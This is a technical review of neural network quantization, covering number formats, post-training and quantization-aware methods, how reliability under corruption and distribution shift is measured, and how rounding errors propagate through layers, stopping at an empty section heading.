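# Quantization of neural networks and its effects on reliability under noise and distribution shift

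## What quantization does to a neural network

Quantization means storing a neural network's numbers, and calculating with them, in fewer bits than the network used during training, for example 8 or 4 bits instead of 32 or 16. The quantized network takes up less memory, runs faster on suitable hardware and uses less energy, so developers quantize models for phones, cameras and cars, as well as large language models in data centres. Quantization also introduces a small error into almost every number. These errors often reduce accuracy very little on clean test data. Whether the same is true for blurry photographs, misspelt questions, unfamiliar objects or inputs that someone has tampered with depends a good deal on how the quantization works.

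A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds an offset called a bias and passes the result through a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The numbers passed from one layer to the next, called activations, differ for every input. The last layer produces output scores called logits, with one per category in an image classifier or one per possible next word fragment (a token) in a language model. The model's answer is usually the option with the highest score.

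### What fewer bits save

Networks usually train with 32-bit floating-point numbers (FP32) or a 16-bit format such as BF16. A language model with 8 billion weights fills 32 gigabytes at 32 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Using fewer bits also reduces energy use, because a processor running a network spends most of its energy multiplying and adding numbers and moving them to and from memory. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021) estimate in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* that going from 32 to 8 bits cuts memory by a factor of 4 and the computation needed for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16, since the computation needed for digital arithmetic can grow with the square of the number of bits.

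Savings on a real machine can be much smaller. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the energy that one Nvidia H100 graphics processor used per token while Qwen3-32B, an open language model with about 32 billion weights, solved arithmetic word problems. Answering one question at a time, the BF16 model used 12.85 joules per token and a version with 4-bit weights used 8.16. Answering 64 questions at once, they used 0.30 and 0.227. Making the weights a quarter of the size cut energy use by 36% for one question and 24% for 64. The savings were probably less than 75% because the 4-bit version kept its activations, and so its arithmetic, at 16 bits. They were probably smaller with 64 questions because the questions share the energy used to fetch the weights, which leaves less for smaller weights to save.

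### The quantizer

The standard method lays an evenly spaced grid over a range of values and moves every number to a grid point. The grid has a bit-width, a step size s (the distance between neighbouring points) and an integer z, the zero-point, which fixes where zero falls. A real number x becomes an integer q, and the recovered value x̂ stands in for x from then on:

    q = clamp(round(x / s) + z, q_min, q_max)
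    x̂ = s (q − z)

The clamp replaces any value outside the available integer range with the nearest limit. The limits are −128 and 127 for signed 8-bit integers and −8 and 7 for signed 4-bit integers.

For values between −1 and 1 with z = 0, the step size is 1/127 at 8 bits and 1/7 at 4 bits. At 8 bits, 0.30 is 38.1 steps from zero, so it rounds to the integer 38 and converts back to 38/127, or 0.299. At 4 bits, it is 2.1 steps from zero, so it rounds to 2 and converts back to 2/7, or 0.286. A value of 1.6 is outside the range, so at either bit-width it maps to the largest integer and converts back to 1. This is called clipping, and using more bits does not reduce it.

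A wider range would avoid clipping the 1.6 but make rounding coarser for every other value. If the 4-bit grid covers −1.6 to 1.6, the step size grows to 0.229, and 0.30 rounds to 0.229 instead of 0.286. Rounding can change a value by at most half a step, while clipping can change it by any amount, and every quantization method has to balance the two errors. The tradeoff is worst when a few values are far larger than the rest, which is common in the activations of language models.

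Setting the zero-point z to 0 gives a symmetric range, which suits weights because they tend to spread about evenly around zero. Activations are often lopsided, and after a ReLU none are negative, so a symmetric grid of signed integers would waste half its points. For activations between 0 and 6, an asymmetric 8-bit grid has a step size of 6/255 (about 0.024), compared with 6/127 (about 0.047) for the symmetric one. Giving weights a nonzero zero-point too would add a term to the product of weight and activation that the hardware would have to compute for every input. Nagel and colleagues therefore recommend symmetric quantization for weights and asymmetric quantization for activations.

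The effect of quantization also depends on how many numbers share a step size. A whole weight matrix can share one (per-tensor quantization), each output channel can have its own (per-channel), or each small block of weights can (per-group). Nagel and colleagues tested MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, on the ImageNet benchmark. It classified 71.72% of the images correctly in FP32, 70.65% with 8-bit numbers and one step size per weight channel, and 0.12% with 8-bit numbers and one step size per tensor, which is about chance for ImageNet's thousand categories. The weights in some channels were many times larger than in others, so a shared step size that fitted the large ones was too coarse for the small ones. Rescaling neighbouring layers to give their channels similar ranges, which barely changes the network's accuracy in FP32, raised per-tensor accuracy to 69.91%.

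### Weights, activations and number formats

Developers can quantize the weights alone or the weights and activations together. The usual shorthand gives the number of bits for each. Red Hat's guide *Supported AI accelerator model quantization formats* uses W8A8 for 8-bit weights and 8-bit activations, W4A8 for 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, and W4A16 for weight-only quantization to 4 bits. Weight-only quantization shrinks the model and the amount of data read from memory, but the multiplications still run at 16 bits. Quantizing the activations as well reduces the computation needed for the multiplications but adds error that varies with the input.

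Because activations depend on the input, their range can be set either in advance or while the model runs. For a static range, the developer runs a small sample of inputs, the calibration data, through the model and fixes the range before the model is used. A dynamic range is computed from the activations as the model runs, for instance separately for each token. vLLM is a widely used open-source program that serves language models, and its compression guide, *Choosing the right compression scheme*, lists dynamic formats that need no calibration data. Dynamic ranges take some extra computation in use, but they adapt to the inputs, whereas a static range can be wrong for inputs unlike the calibration data.

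The integer grid described so far is evenly spaced. A floating-point number has an exponent as well as a fraction, so its grid is fine near zero and coarse further out. In the 4-bit floating-point format (FP4) now in common use, the available magnitudes are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each multiplied by a step size. These cover a wide range better than the integers 0 to 7 do, but with less detail at the top. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that floating point helps most with activations, whose range varies a lot, while integers often serve just as well for weights. It also notes that outliers are still a problem for FP4, though a smaller one.

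4-bit floating-point formats can represent only a few values, so they depend on small groups of numbers that share a scale. MXFP4, an open standard, uses groups of 32 and scales that must be powers of two. NVFP4, Nvidia's format, uses groups of 16 and 8-bit scales that can have a fractional part. In NVFP4 the scales add half a bit per weight, so each weight takes up 4.5 bits and the model shrinks at most about 3.6-fold from BF16. Red Hat (2026) reports a reduction of roughly 3.3-fold for Qwen3-235B, a large open model, presumably because parts of the model stay at higher precision.

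According to Song and colleagues, 8-bit integers are the mature choice as of 2026 for quantizing both weights and activations (W8A8), while 4-bit integers are used mostly for weights alone. vLLM's guide recommends 8-bit floating point (FP8) on Nvidia Hopper and newer processors, and 4-bit floating point where compression matters most. Some models are now released in 4-bit formats, such as OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, whose native format is MXFP4.

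How much accuracy a quantized model loses depends on the task as well as the format. When Verma compared Llama-3.1-8B in BF16 and in NVFP4, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 85.8% to 82.0%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it fell from 57.7% to 56.4%, which is less than the reported uncertainty. Each test used only 200 questions and one pair of models, so the results are weak evidence about NVFP4 in general, but they suggest that a single benchmark can be misleading.

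### Quantizing a finished model

Post-training quantization quantizes a trained model without retraining it. *Benchmarking the Reliability of Post-training Quantization* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides the process into three steps. First, the developer collects calibration data, usually a random sample of the training set in research and often a sample of real inputs in industry. Second, the developer chooses the bit-width and type of grid. Third, the developer searches for the step sizes, and sometimes the individual roundings, that keep the quantized model closest to the original.

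The simplest way to set a range is to use the smallest and largest values. This avoids clipping, but a single outlier widens the range and makes rounding coarser for every value. Another method searches for the range that minimises the mean squared difference between the original and quantized values, accepting some clipping. For ResNet-18, a small image classifier with 69.68% accuracy in FP32, Nagel and colleagues found the two methods about equally accurate at 8 bits. With 4-bit activations and FP32 weights, accuracy was 18.82% with the smallest-to-largest range and 31.40% with the squared-error range. Accuracy rose further to 59.07% when they instead chose the last layer's range to best preserve the model's output probabilities. They did this because the prediction depends mainly on a few large scores in that layer's output, which also contains many small ones.

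Rounding each weight to the nearest grid point minimizes the error in each weight, but not necessarily the error in the layer's output, where the weight errors add up. Suppose two weights are both 0.4, the step size is 1 and both inputs are 1. The true output is 0.8. Nearest rounding turns both weights into 0 and gives an output of 0, while rounding one up and the other down gives 1, which is closer. AdaRound, a method by Nagel and others, uses calibration data to decide whether to round each weight up or down, so that the layer's output stays close to the original. On ResNet-18 with 4-bit weights, accuracy was 23.99% with nearest rounding and 68.60% with AdaRound.

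With these steps in sequence, ResNet-50, a larger relative, lost 0.2 points at W8A8 and 0.9 at W4A8, both with one step size per tensor. The precision score of EfficientDet-D1, which locates objects in photographs, fell further, from 40.08 to 38.29 at W8A8. At W4A8 it fell to 0.31 with one step size per tensor, but only to 35.08 with one per channel.

Methods for language models build on the same ideas. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights one column at a time and, after each column, adjusts the remaining weights to cancel part of the error in the layer's output. AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) uses calibration data to find the weights that multiply large activations. Before rounding, it scales those weights up and the activations down to match, so that rounding affects the most influential weights least. Red Hat's *Supported model compression workflows* lists both as methods for 4-bit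 integer weights with unquantized activations.

Rotation-based methods, such as SpinQuant and QuIP, reduce outliers by multiplying the activations by a rotation matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse. The two cancel in full precision, but the rotation spreads a large value over many channels. For example, rotating the pair (4, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (2.8, 2.8), which fits in a smaller range. Rotation also changes which number format works best. *A Comprehensive Evaluation on Quantization Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) compared 4-bit floating point with 4-bit integers on the small model Llama-3.2-1B. When each channel had a single step size, floating point did better after a rescaling step, and integers did better after a rotation, which leaves values more evenly spread. The two formats hardly differed when smaller groups of values shared a step size.

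### Training with the rounding in place

Quantization-aware training puts the rounding into the training process, so that the weights settle where rounding does little harm. The difficulty is that rounding is a staircase. Training works by computing how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, and on a staircase a slight move changes nothing, except at the edge of a step, where the derivative does not exist. The usual way round this is the straight-through estimator. The network uses the rounded values when it computes its output, and the gradient computation then treats the rounding as if it were a straight line:

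    ∂x̂/∂x ≈ 1 if x lies inside the range, 0 if x was clipped

Training also keeps a high-precision copy of every weight. In the earlier example, the weight 0.30 rounds to 2/7 on the 4-bit grid with step size 1/7, and an update of 0.001 would be lost if the program stored only the integer. In the high-precision copy, such updates add up, and once the weight passes 0.357, the midpoint between two grid points, its rounded value jumps to 3/7. A weight near a midpoint may flip back and forth between two grid points. Song and colleagues count this oscillation, along with the inaccurate gradients of the straight-through estimator, among the main reasons training becomes unstable at very low bit-widths.

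*RobustMQ* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) briefly describes three image classification methods that recur in research on reliability. DoReFa clips activations to the fixed range 0 to 1 and then quantizes them. PACT learns the clipping threshold for activations, so the balance between clipping and rounding is set during training. LSQ (learned step size quantization) learns the step size in the same way. A straight-through gradient makes this possible, and clipped values contribute heavily to it. On the 4-bit grid above, the gradient of the recovered value with respect to the step size is −0.1 for an original value of 0.30 and 7 for 1.6, which is clipped.

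Quantization-aware training makes 4-bit activations much more usable. With the best range setting alone, ResNet-18 reached 59.07% accuracy with 4-bit activations and FP32 weights. With the quantization-aware training of Nagel and colleagues, it reached 68.83% with both weights and activations at 4 bits. Accuracy still drops at lower precision. In results collected by Song and colleagues, DeiT-S, a small image transformer, ended one point above its FP32 accuracy with 4-bit weights and activations, probably because of the additional training, but 7.8 points below it at 2 bits. The method also needs training data, time, and memory for the high-precision copies, which Song and colleagues call prohibitive for models with billions of weights. Post-training quantization is therefore usually tried first for large language models.

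### What can disturb a quantized model

A quantized network makes rounding errors on every input, including inputs that are already corrupted. A corruption is an accidental degradation of the input that leaves its meaning intact, such as noise, blur, fog, heavy image compression or a typing error. Xiao and colleagues tested 15 kinds of image corruption, as well as the tiny differences in pixel values that arise when two programs decode or resize the same picture differently.

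Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build the model and the data it receives in use. A blurred photograph of a dog is a corrupted input, whereas a model trained on photographs faces a shift when it has to recognise dogs in pencil sketches, even sharp ones. Quantization adds another possible source of shift, because the calibration data may also differ from the data in use.

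An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to cause an error, normally by no more than a set distance ε. Given an original input x, the attacker looks for an input x′ within ε of x that the model gets wrong. The attacker picks the direction, out of very many, in which the model is weakest, so random noise of the same size may do no harm.

Hardware faults affect the stored numbers or the calculation rather than the input. A bit in memory may flip, or a circuit that computes with analogue voltages may return slightly different results each time. If a weight of 0.30 is stored as the 8-bit integer 38, flipping the leading bit changes the integer to −90, and the network then multiplies by −0.709.

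## How changes in reliability are measured

The simplest measure of reliability is a model's accuracy after a tester has added a disturbance, such as fog or noise, to every test case:

    A_c = (cases right under disturbance c) / (all cases)

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test of image classifiers on corrupted images. It applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity, and researchers often report the average over all 75 combinations. That average gives frosted-glass blur the same weight as JPEG compression, which is far more common in phone photos, and it can hide a large drop in performance on a single corruption.

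### Relative drop

A model with higher clean accuracy tends to have higher accuracy under noise too, so many studies also report the fraction of its accuracy that a model loses:

    relative drop = (A_clean − A_c) / A_clean

Accuracy under noise and relative drop in accuracy can rank models differently. Suppose noise takes model A from 80% to 50% and model B from 75% to 48%. Model A has lost 30/80 of its accuracy, or 37.5%, and model B 27/75, or 36%. Model A is the better choice for noisy inputs because it is still more accurate, even though its relative drop is larger. Relative drop is more useful for judging whether quantization has made a network more fragile, but it makes models that were poor to begin with look better. A model that falls from 10% to 9%, for example, has a relative drop of only 10%.

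A model can be more accurate than another on corrupted images and still lose a larger share of its clean accuracy. Xiao and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with learned step sizes at 8 and at 6 bits. Averaged over the corruptions, the 8-bit model was more accurate (40.06% against 40.04%) but had the larger relative drop (48.34% against 48.24%). These gaps are too small to matter, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found a large one between older and newer classifiers. They expressed each model's error rate on corrupted images as a percentage of AlexNet's, an early classifier, and the much newer ResNet-50 scored 76.7. When they compared how much the error rate rose from clean to corrupted images, the newer networks were no better than AlexNet, so almost all of the improvement had come from higher clean accuracy.

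### Stability and single classes

Flip probability measures how often a model changes its answer when the input barely changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich made sequences of more than 30 frames from single photographs, for instance by sliding the picture one pixel at a time, and counted the changes between neighbouring frames:

    FP = P( f(x_j) ≠ f(x_{j−1}) )

Flip probability is the fraction of steps in an image sequence at which a model's answer changes from one frame to the next. If the answer changes three times over 31 frames, the flip probability is 3/30, or 0.1. For random noise, where the frames have no natural order, the measure instead compares each frame with the clean original. Flip probability does not depend on whether the answers are right, so a model that answers "dog" to everything has a perfect score of 0. It also compares a model only with itself, whereas "flip" alone usually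 means a test case on which a quantized model and its full-precision original give different answers.

Average accuracy can also hide the loss of a whole category. On a test with a thousand equally common classes, a class that falls from 80% to zero lowers the average by only 0.08 points. Worst-class accuracy looks for this case:

    worst-class accuracy = min over classes k of (cases of class k right / cases of class k)

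Worst-class accuracy is a noisy measure. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images for 1,000 classes, or about 50 per class, so one image changes a class's accuracy by 2 percentage points. The lowest of the 1,000 class accuracies is therefore partly due to chance.

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks for each setting and tested whether compression changed each class's accuracy by more or less than it changed the average. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, 8-bit integer quantization lowered average accuracy by 0.22 or 0.58 points, depending on the method, and significantly changed the relative accuracy of 119 or 144 classes. For 16-bit floating point, the count was 58. At the significance threshold of 0.05, about 50 of the 1,000 classes would pass by chance, so the 16-bit result is close to no effect, while the 8-bit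 results are probably real.

### Confidence

A classifier turns its logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and researchers usually take the highest one as its confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the test cases into bins by confidence, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right:

    ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b and N is the total. The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, where o_i is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

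    Brier = (1/N) Σ_i (conf_i − o_i)²

Lower is better for both. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures something separate, which is how well low confidence identifies errors. The ROC curve plots the share of errors flagged against the share of correct answers wrongly flagged as the flagging threshold changes. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

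The following made-up models both get 70% of the cases right.

| Model | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.055 | 1 |

Model C has a perfect ECE, but its confidence does not help find errors. Model D's confidence perfectly separates right from wrong answers, but its ECE is poor because its probabilities are not extreme enough. The Brier score favours Model D, but it combines accuracy, calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers in one number, so a worse score after quantization may mean more errors, worse confidence estimates or both.

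A high ECE is also easy to correct. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, measured an ECE of 0.181 for an 8-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, on multiple-choice questions. After they fitted a simple correction on half of the questions, the ECE on the other half was 0.032, and the model's answers were unchanged. AUROC can mislead in comparisons between models because each model is scored on its own errors. A quantized model that makes many additional errors, all at low confidence, can have a higher AUROC than the original.

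AUROC works the same way for unfamiliar inputs, with "unfamiliar" in place of "wrong". It does not depend on how common such inputs are, so it can be high even when most alarms are false. If 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest raises more than 50 false alarms for each real one. *RobustART* (2021), a benchmark of image classifiers, used the area under the precision-recall curve instead. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, so this measure depends on how rare unfamiliar inputs are, and results cannot be compared between test sets with different proportions of them.

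### Flips

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 cases right, and quantization makes 40 of its right answers wrong and 40 of its wrong answers right. Accuracy is still 80%, but a user who depended on one of the 40 lost answers is worse off. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) shows that if both models have accuracy α, the share of cases that both get right can be anything from max(0, 2α − 1) to α. At 60% accuracy that range is 20% to 60%, so up to 40% of all cases could go from right to wrong, and another 40% from wrong to right, without changing accuracy.

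In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) measured flips, answers that change between right and wrong after quantization, in chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families. Six quantization schemes kept accuracy within 2% of the 16-bit models on seven tasks, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only the scheme with 8-bit weights and unquantized activations avoided large numbers of flips. Dutta and colleagues did not count changes from one wrong answer to another. Including them would have raised the multiple-choice counts by roughly 20 to 40%. Other studies do include them, so flip rates from different papers may not be comparable.

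Gains and losses nearly cancel, which is surprising because a wrong answer counts as a gain only if it changes to the one right option. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin, the gap between the model's first and second choices. For Llama-2-70B on MMLU, the average margin was 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Answers with small margins are easier to change, and one 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the right answers but 13.2% of the wrong ones.

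It is less clear whether flips matter to users. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, GPT-4 graded the 16-bit Llama-2-70B at 7.43 out of 10 and its quantized versions between 6.80 and 7.23. Some quantized versions of the smaller models scored higher than their originals, which Dutta and colleagues attributed to noise in the grading. They call flips a warning that a model's behaviour has changed, which may or may not make its answers worse in use.

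Later work on newer models found the same pattern. In Khan and T's tests, Qwen3-0.6B answered 49.6% of the questions correctly at 16 bits, 49.5% at 8 bits and 49.8% at 6 bits. The 8-bit copy's answers differed from the 16-bit model's on 5.0% of the questions, and the 6-bit copy's differed from the 8-bit copy's on 15.8%. Disagreement between two copies predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.684, against 0.682 for the uncertainty in the 8-bit copy's own probabilities, which requires no extra computation.

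### Flips under distribution shift

In *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022) studied how shifted data affect flips, which they call disagreements. They used four datasets (handwritten digits, small photographs, wildlife camera pictures and film reviews), eight networks and 42 shifted test sets. They quantized the networks to 8-bit integers and 16-bit floating point with TensorFlow Lite and Core ML, Google's and Apple's tools for running models on phones.

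In 241 of 294 comparisons, the shifted data produced more disagreements between a quantized model and its original than the ordinary test data did. The largest increase, 5.28 percentage points, was for an 8-bit version of LeNet-1, a small digit classifier. It disagreed with its original on 14 of 10,000 clean images and on 542 of 10,000 with artificial fog, but its accuracy under fog was 0.78 percentage points higher than the original's. A 16-bit DenseNet-121 had exactly the same accuracy as its original on pictures from unfamiliar wildlife cameras, although the two disagreed on 216 of them.

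Disagreements between the quantized models and their originals are given as raw counts, which is a problem for the wildlife data because the test sets differ in size. The ordinary set has 8,154 pictures, and the shifted one must be larger, since one quantized model disagreed with its original on 14,279 of its pictures. Some of the increase in disagreements on the wildlife data therefore comes from having more pictures. The wildlife comparisons are only a small part of the 294, however, so the overall finding does not depend on them. The networks are small by current standards, and none went below 8 bits.

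Hu and colleagues found that inputs on which the original and quantized networks disagreed had small margins. In 23 of 30 settings, a simple classifier using the margin separated these inputs from others with an AUROC above 0.9. Adding them to the training data and training the network further did not reduce the total number of disagreements, because new ones appeared.

Hooker and colleagues used repeated training to find the images on which compression changes a network's predictions. They compared the most common prediction among 30 uncompressed networks with the most common among 30 compressed ones, and marked each ImageNet image where the two differed. This test marked 2,093 or 2,193 of the 50,000 images for 8-bit integer quantization, depending on the method, but it also marked 2,019 for 16-bit floating point, which barely changed accuracy. Most of the marked images are therefore probably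 ones on which any two groups of networks would differ.

Their closer study of the marked images covered pruning, which removes weights instead of storing them in fewer bits. Uncompressed networks correctly classified only 39.81% of the images marked in the pruning study, compared with 76.75% of all images. Human reviewers thought the official label was wrong or inadequate for 20% of the marked images, compared with 9% of the others. Some of the accuracy lost to compression may therefore be on images with wrong or inadequate labels.

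### Distance between two models' outputs

A flip happens only when the top answer changes. KL divergence also registers smaller movements. For a language model, it compares the probabilities p that the full-precision model gives to each possible next token v with the quantized model's probabilities q, and averages over T positions in a text:

    KL = (1/T) Σ_t Σ_v p_t(v) · log( p_t(v) / q_t(v) )

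It is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical. It is easy to compute because it doesn't require correct answers, and developers often use it to choose between quantized versions of a model.

KL measures how far a model has moved, and the movement may be for better or worse. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, write a quantized model's score as

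    score_q = score_ref + volume · (2f − 1) / N

where the volume is the number of cases that changed between right and wrong, and f is the fraction of those that improved. In the example with 40 gains and 40 losses, f is 0.5 and the score stays the same. With 30 gains and 50 losses the volume is still 80, but the score falls by 2 points.

Nikolić and colleagues tested 28 quantized versions of one language model and 41 of another. Across all versions, higher KL went with lower benchmark scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86. Among the versions closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24. This is partly a result of how they defined that group, since they set its boundary where the correlation stopped being significant. But KL still tracked the volume of changes within the group (0.94 and 0.55), which fits their explanation. Their company, ByteShape, published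 some of the versions tested.

Quantized models with the same average KL can also differ in how many answers they change. Suppose one model has a KL of 0.01 at each of 100 positions, and another has a KL of 1 at one position and 0 at the other 99. Both average 0.01. For small disturbances, the chance of a flip grows roughly with the square root of KL, so the first model should change about ten times as many answers.

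Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 language models. KL misranked 10.8% of pairs in which the two copies came from different models and were measured on different texts. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between p and q, misranked 1.3% of those pairs. When both copies came from the same model and were measured on the same text, KL misranked only 0.2% of pairs. KL therefore works for comparing copies of one model on one text, but KL figures from different papers are hard to compare.

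### Choices that decide a comparison

Researchers can compare a 4-bit model with the 16-bit model it came from, which isolates the effect of quantization. They can also compare it with a smaller 16-bit model that takes up the same memory, which shows a developer with a fixed amount of memory which model to use. A 4-bit model may do worse than its original but better than the smaller model. The flip counts above all come from comparisons of a model with its own compressed copies or, in Hooker and colleagues' case, with compressed versions of the same architecture.

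Many studies also simulate quantization, as Khan and T did, by rounding the numbers to the grid, converting them back and then calculating in ordinary floating point. This is convenient and often accurate. In Felicio's tests with real low-precision formats, the ratio of flips to total variation stayed within the range found in simulation for 37 of 38 models. However, simulation can miss some failures, such as the infinite or undefined outputs that the FP8 software Felicio tried produced in 10 of 12 runs. Results also vary between tools at the same bit-width. On ordinary wildlife pictures, Hu and colleagues' 8-bit DenseNet-121 lost 18.96 points with TensorFlow Lite and 8.34 with Core ML.

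Different random samples of calibration data give different step sizes and therefore slightly different models. Repeating the quantization with several samples shows how large this effect is. The number of flips also gives a rough idea of the uncertainty in an accuracy difference. If each of the 80 changes in the earlier example were equally likely to go either way, the accuracy difference would have a standard deviation of √80/1000, or about 0.9 points. A quantized model that scores one point above or below its original on 1,000 questions may therefore be no better or worse.

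Finally, researchers sometimes exclude models that quantize very badly. Xiao and colleagues excluded 12 of their 48 quantized classifiers because training had not converged, including 9 of the 12 that used 2-bit numbers. This is reasonable, because a model near chance has almost no accuracy left to lose and its relative drop means little. But their 2-bit results describe only the remaining three models, all ResNets, and a developer who quantizes another network to 2 bits may well find that training does not converge.

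## How rounding errors arise, travel through layers and change answers

A quantized network gives a different answer from the full-precision network when its many small rounding errors, combined and carried through the layers, exceed the margin between the two highest output scores. How often this happens depends on the step size, the input and how each layer changes the errors it receives.

### The size of one error

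If the grid is fine compared with the spread of the values, a value is equally likely to lie anywhere between two grid points. With a step size s, the rounding error e is then equally likely to be anything from −s/2 to s/2. Its average is zero, and its variance (the average of its square) is

    E[e²] = (1/s) ∫ e² de, from −s/2 to s/2, = s²/12

The standard deviation of the rounding error is about 0.29 steps. For weights between −1 and 1, this is 0.0023 at 8 bits (step size 1/127) and 0.041 at 4 bits (step size 1/7). Removing one bit leaves about half as many grid points for the same range, so the step size roughly doubles and the error variance roughly quadruples.

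This model fails when the grid is too coarse. *8-bit Numerical Formats for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives the condition under which it holds, drawn from work by Widrow and others in signal processing. For values that follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), the condition is a step size below about twice their standard deviation.

Suppose a layer's weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, except for a single weight of 1 that sets the range. A symmetric 2-bit grid has only the points −1, 0 and 1, so every other weight rounds to 0. With a step of s = 1, the formula s²/12 gives an error variance of 0.083, but the actual variance is about 0.01, the variance of the weights themselves. The smaller variance is misleading because each error exactly cancels its weight, so the layer loses almost everything it computed.

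Theorists often avoid the problem with dither, adding a random offset before rounding and subtracting the same offset afterwards. The error is then exactly uniform and independent of the value, provided the grid has no ends (Guo, 2026, *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?*). Ordinary quantizers don't use dither, so a weight that rounds up does so for every input, and its error never averages out.

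### Clipping against step size

The s²/12 formula covers only the values inside the range. With a range from −R to R and b bits, the step size is about 2R/2^b, and the total squared error is roughly

    R² / (3 · 4^b)  +  2 ∫ (x − R)² p(x) dx, from R to ∞

where p is the distribution of the values, which the formula assumes is symmetric around zero. The first term is the rounding error and the second is the clipping error. *Post-training 4-bit quantization of convolution networks for rapid-deployment* (2018) used a sum of this kind to derive the best range directly from the distribution. For a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, it works out as follows.

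| Range | Clipping error | Total at 4 bits | Total at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 | 0.0115 | 0.0167 | 0.0116 |
| ±2.5 | 0.0024 | 0.0105 | 0.0024 |
| ±3 | 0.0004 | 0.0121 | 0.0005 |
| ±4 | 0.000006 | 0.0208 | 0.00009 |
| ±10 | 0 | 0.1302 | 0.0005 |

The best range is about ±2.5 at 4 bits and ±4 at 8 bits, and using the 8-bit range at 4 bits doubles the error. *WUSH-KV* (2026), a paper on compressing the stored activations of language models, proves that the best range for a Gaussian widens without limit as bits are added. The formula is only approximate at very low bit-widths. At 2 bits, the smallest total error it gives is 0.087, but the best evenly spaced grid of four points has an error of 0.119.

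Outliers make the tradeoff worse. The Laplace distribution has more extreme values than a Gaussian with the same variance. At 4 bits its best range is about ±3.6 standard deviations, and even then its total error is 0.023, more than twice the Gaussian's. If a small fraction of otherwise Gaussian values lies 10 standard deviations out, widening the range to include them raises the total error from 0.0105 to 0.13. Keeping the range at ±2.5 standard deviations instead adds a squared error of 7.5² ≈ 56 for each outlier, which gives a lower total error as long as fewer than about 1 value in 470 is an outlier.

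This calculation treats every value as equally important, which is often wrong for activations. If later layers rely on information in a few very large activations, clipping them may do much more damage than their share of the squared error suggests. But widening the range leaves some grid points almost unused, as *NIPQ* (Shin, So and colleagues, 2022) illustrates for a 3-bit grid.

### Errors within a layer

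A layer computes each output as a sum of weights times inputs. If weight w_i has a rounding error e_i and its input is x_i, the errors in the output add up to

    error = Σ e_i x_i        variance = (s²/12) · Σ x_i²

Some rounding errors are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total error grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. With 512 inputs of 0.5 and 4-bit weights between −1 and 1, that standard deviation is 0.47. If every weight were off by half a step in the worst direction, the error would be 18.3. Inputs of zero, which are common after a ReLU, add no error.

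This cancellation depends on the errors averaging zero. If the 512 errors averaged 0.01 instead, they would shift the output by 2.56, more than five times the standard deviation of the random part. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026), which analyses memory faults, derives the general rule that the squared error from random, independent weight changes grows in proportion to the number of nonzero inputs, while the squared error from a shared bias grows with the square of that number. Clipping is one source of bias because it always moves values towards zero.

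The formula also leaves out the relationship between errors and inputs found in real networks. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, split the ratio of signal to error in each layer's output into three parts: the size of the weights relative to their errors, how strongly the inputs line up with the weights, and how strongly the inputs line up with the errors. Reducing the bit-width mainly changed the first part. Changing the task changed only the other two, since the weights and their errors stayed the same.

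One comparison covered encyclopedia text, everyday sentence completions and GSM8K's school mathematics problems, using models with 3-bit weights and unquantized activations. The mathematics problems had the lowest signal-to-error ratio, mostly because their activations lined up more closely with the rounding errors in the weights. So the same quantized weights can produce larger errors on one kind of input than on another, even when no activations are clipped.

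The models also lost more accuracy on reasoning tasks than on common-sense ones. With GPTQ at 3 bits, Llama-3-8B kept 84.7% of its above-chance accuracy on common-sense questions and 59.8% on reasoning. Alignment with the errors may not be the only reason, because the test formats also differ. The reasoning test GSM8K requires the model to write out its answer, where one wrong token can make the rest wrong, while the common-sense tests are multiple choice.

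### When the answer changes

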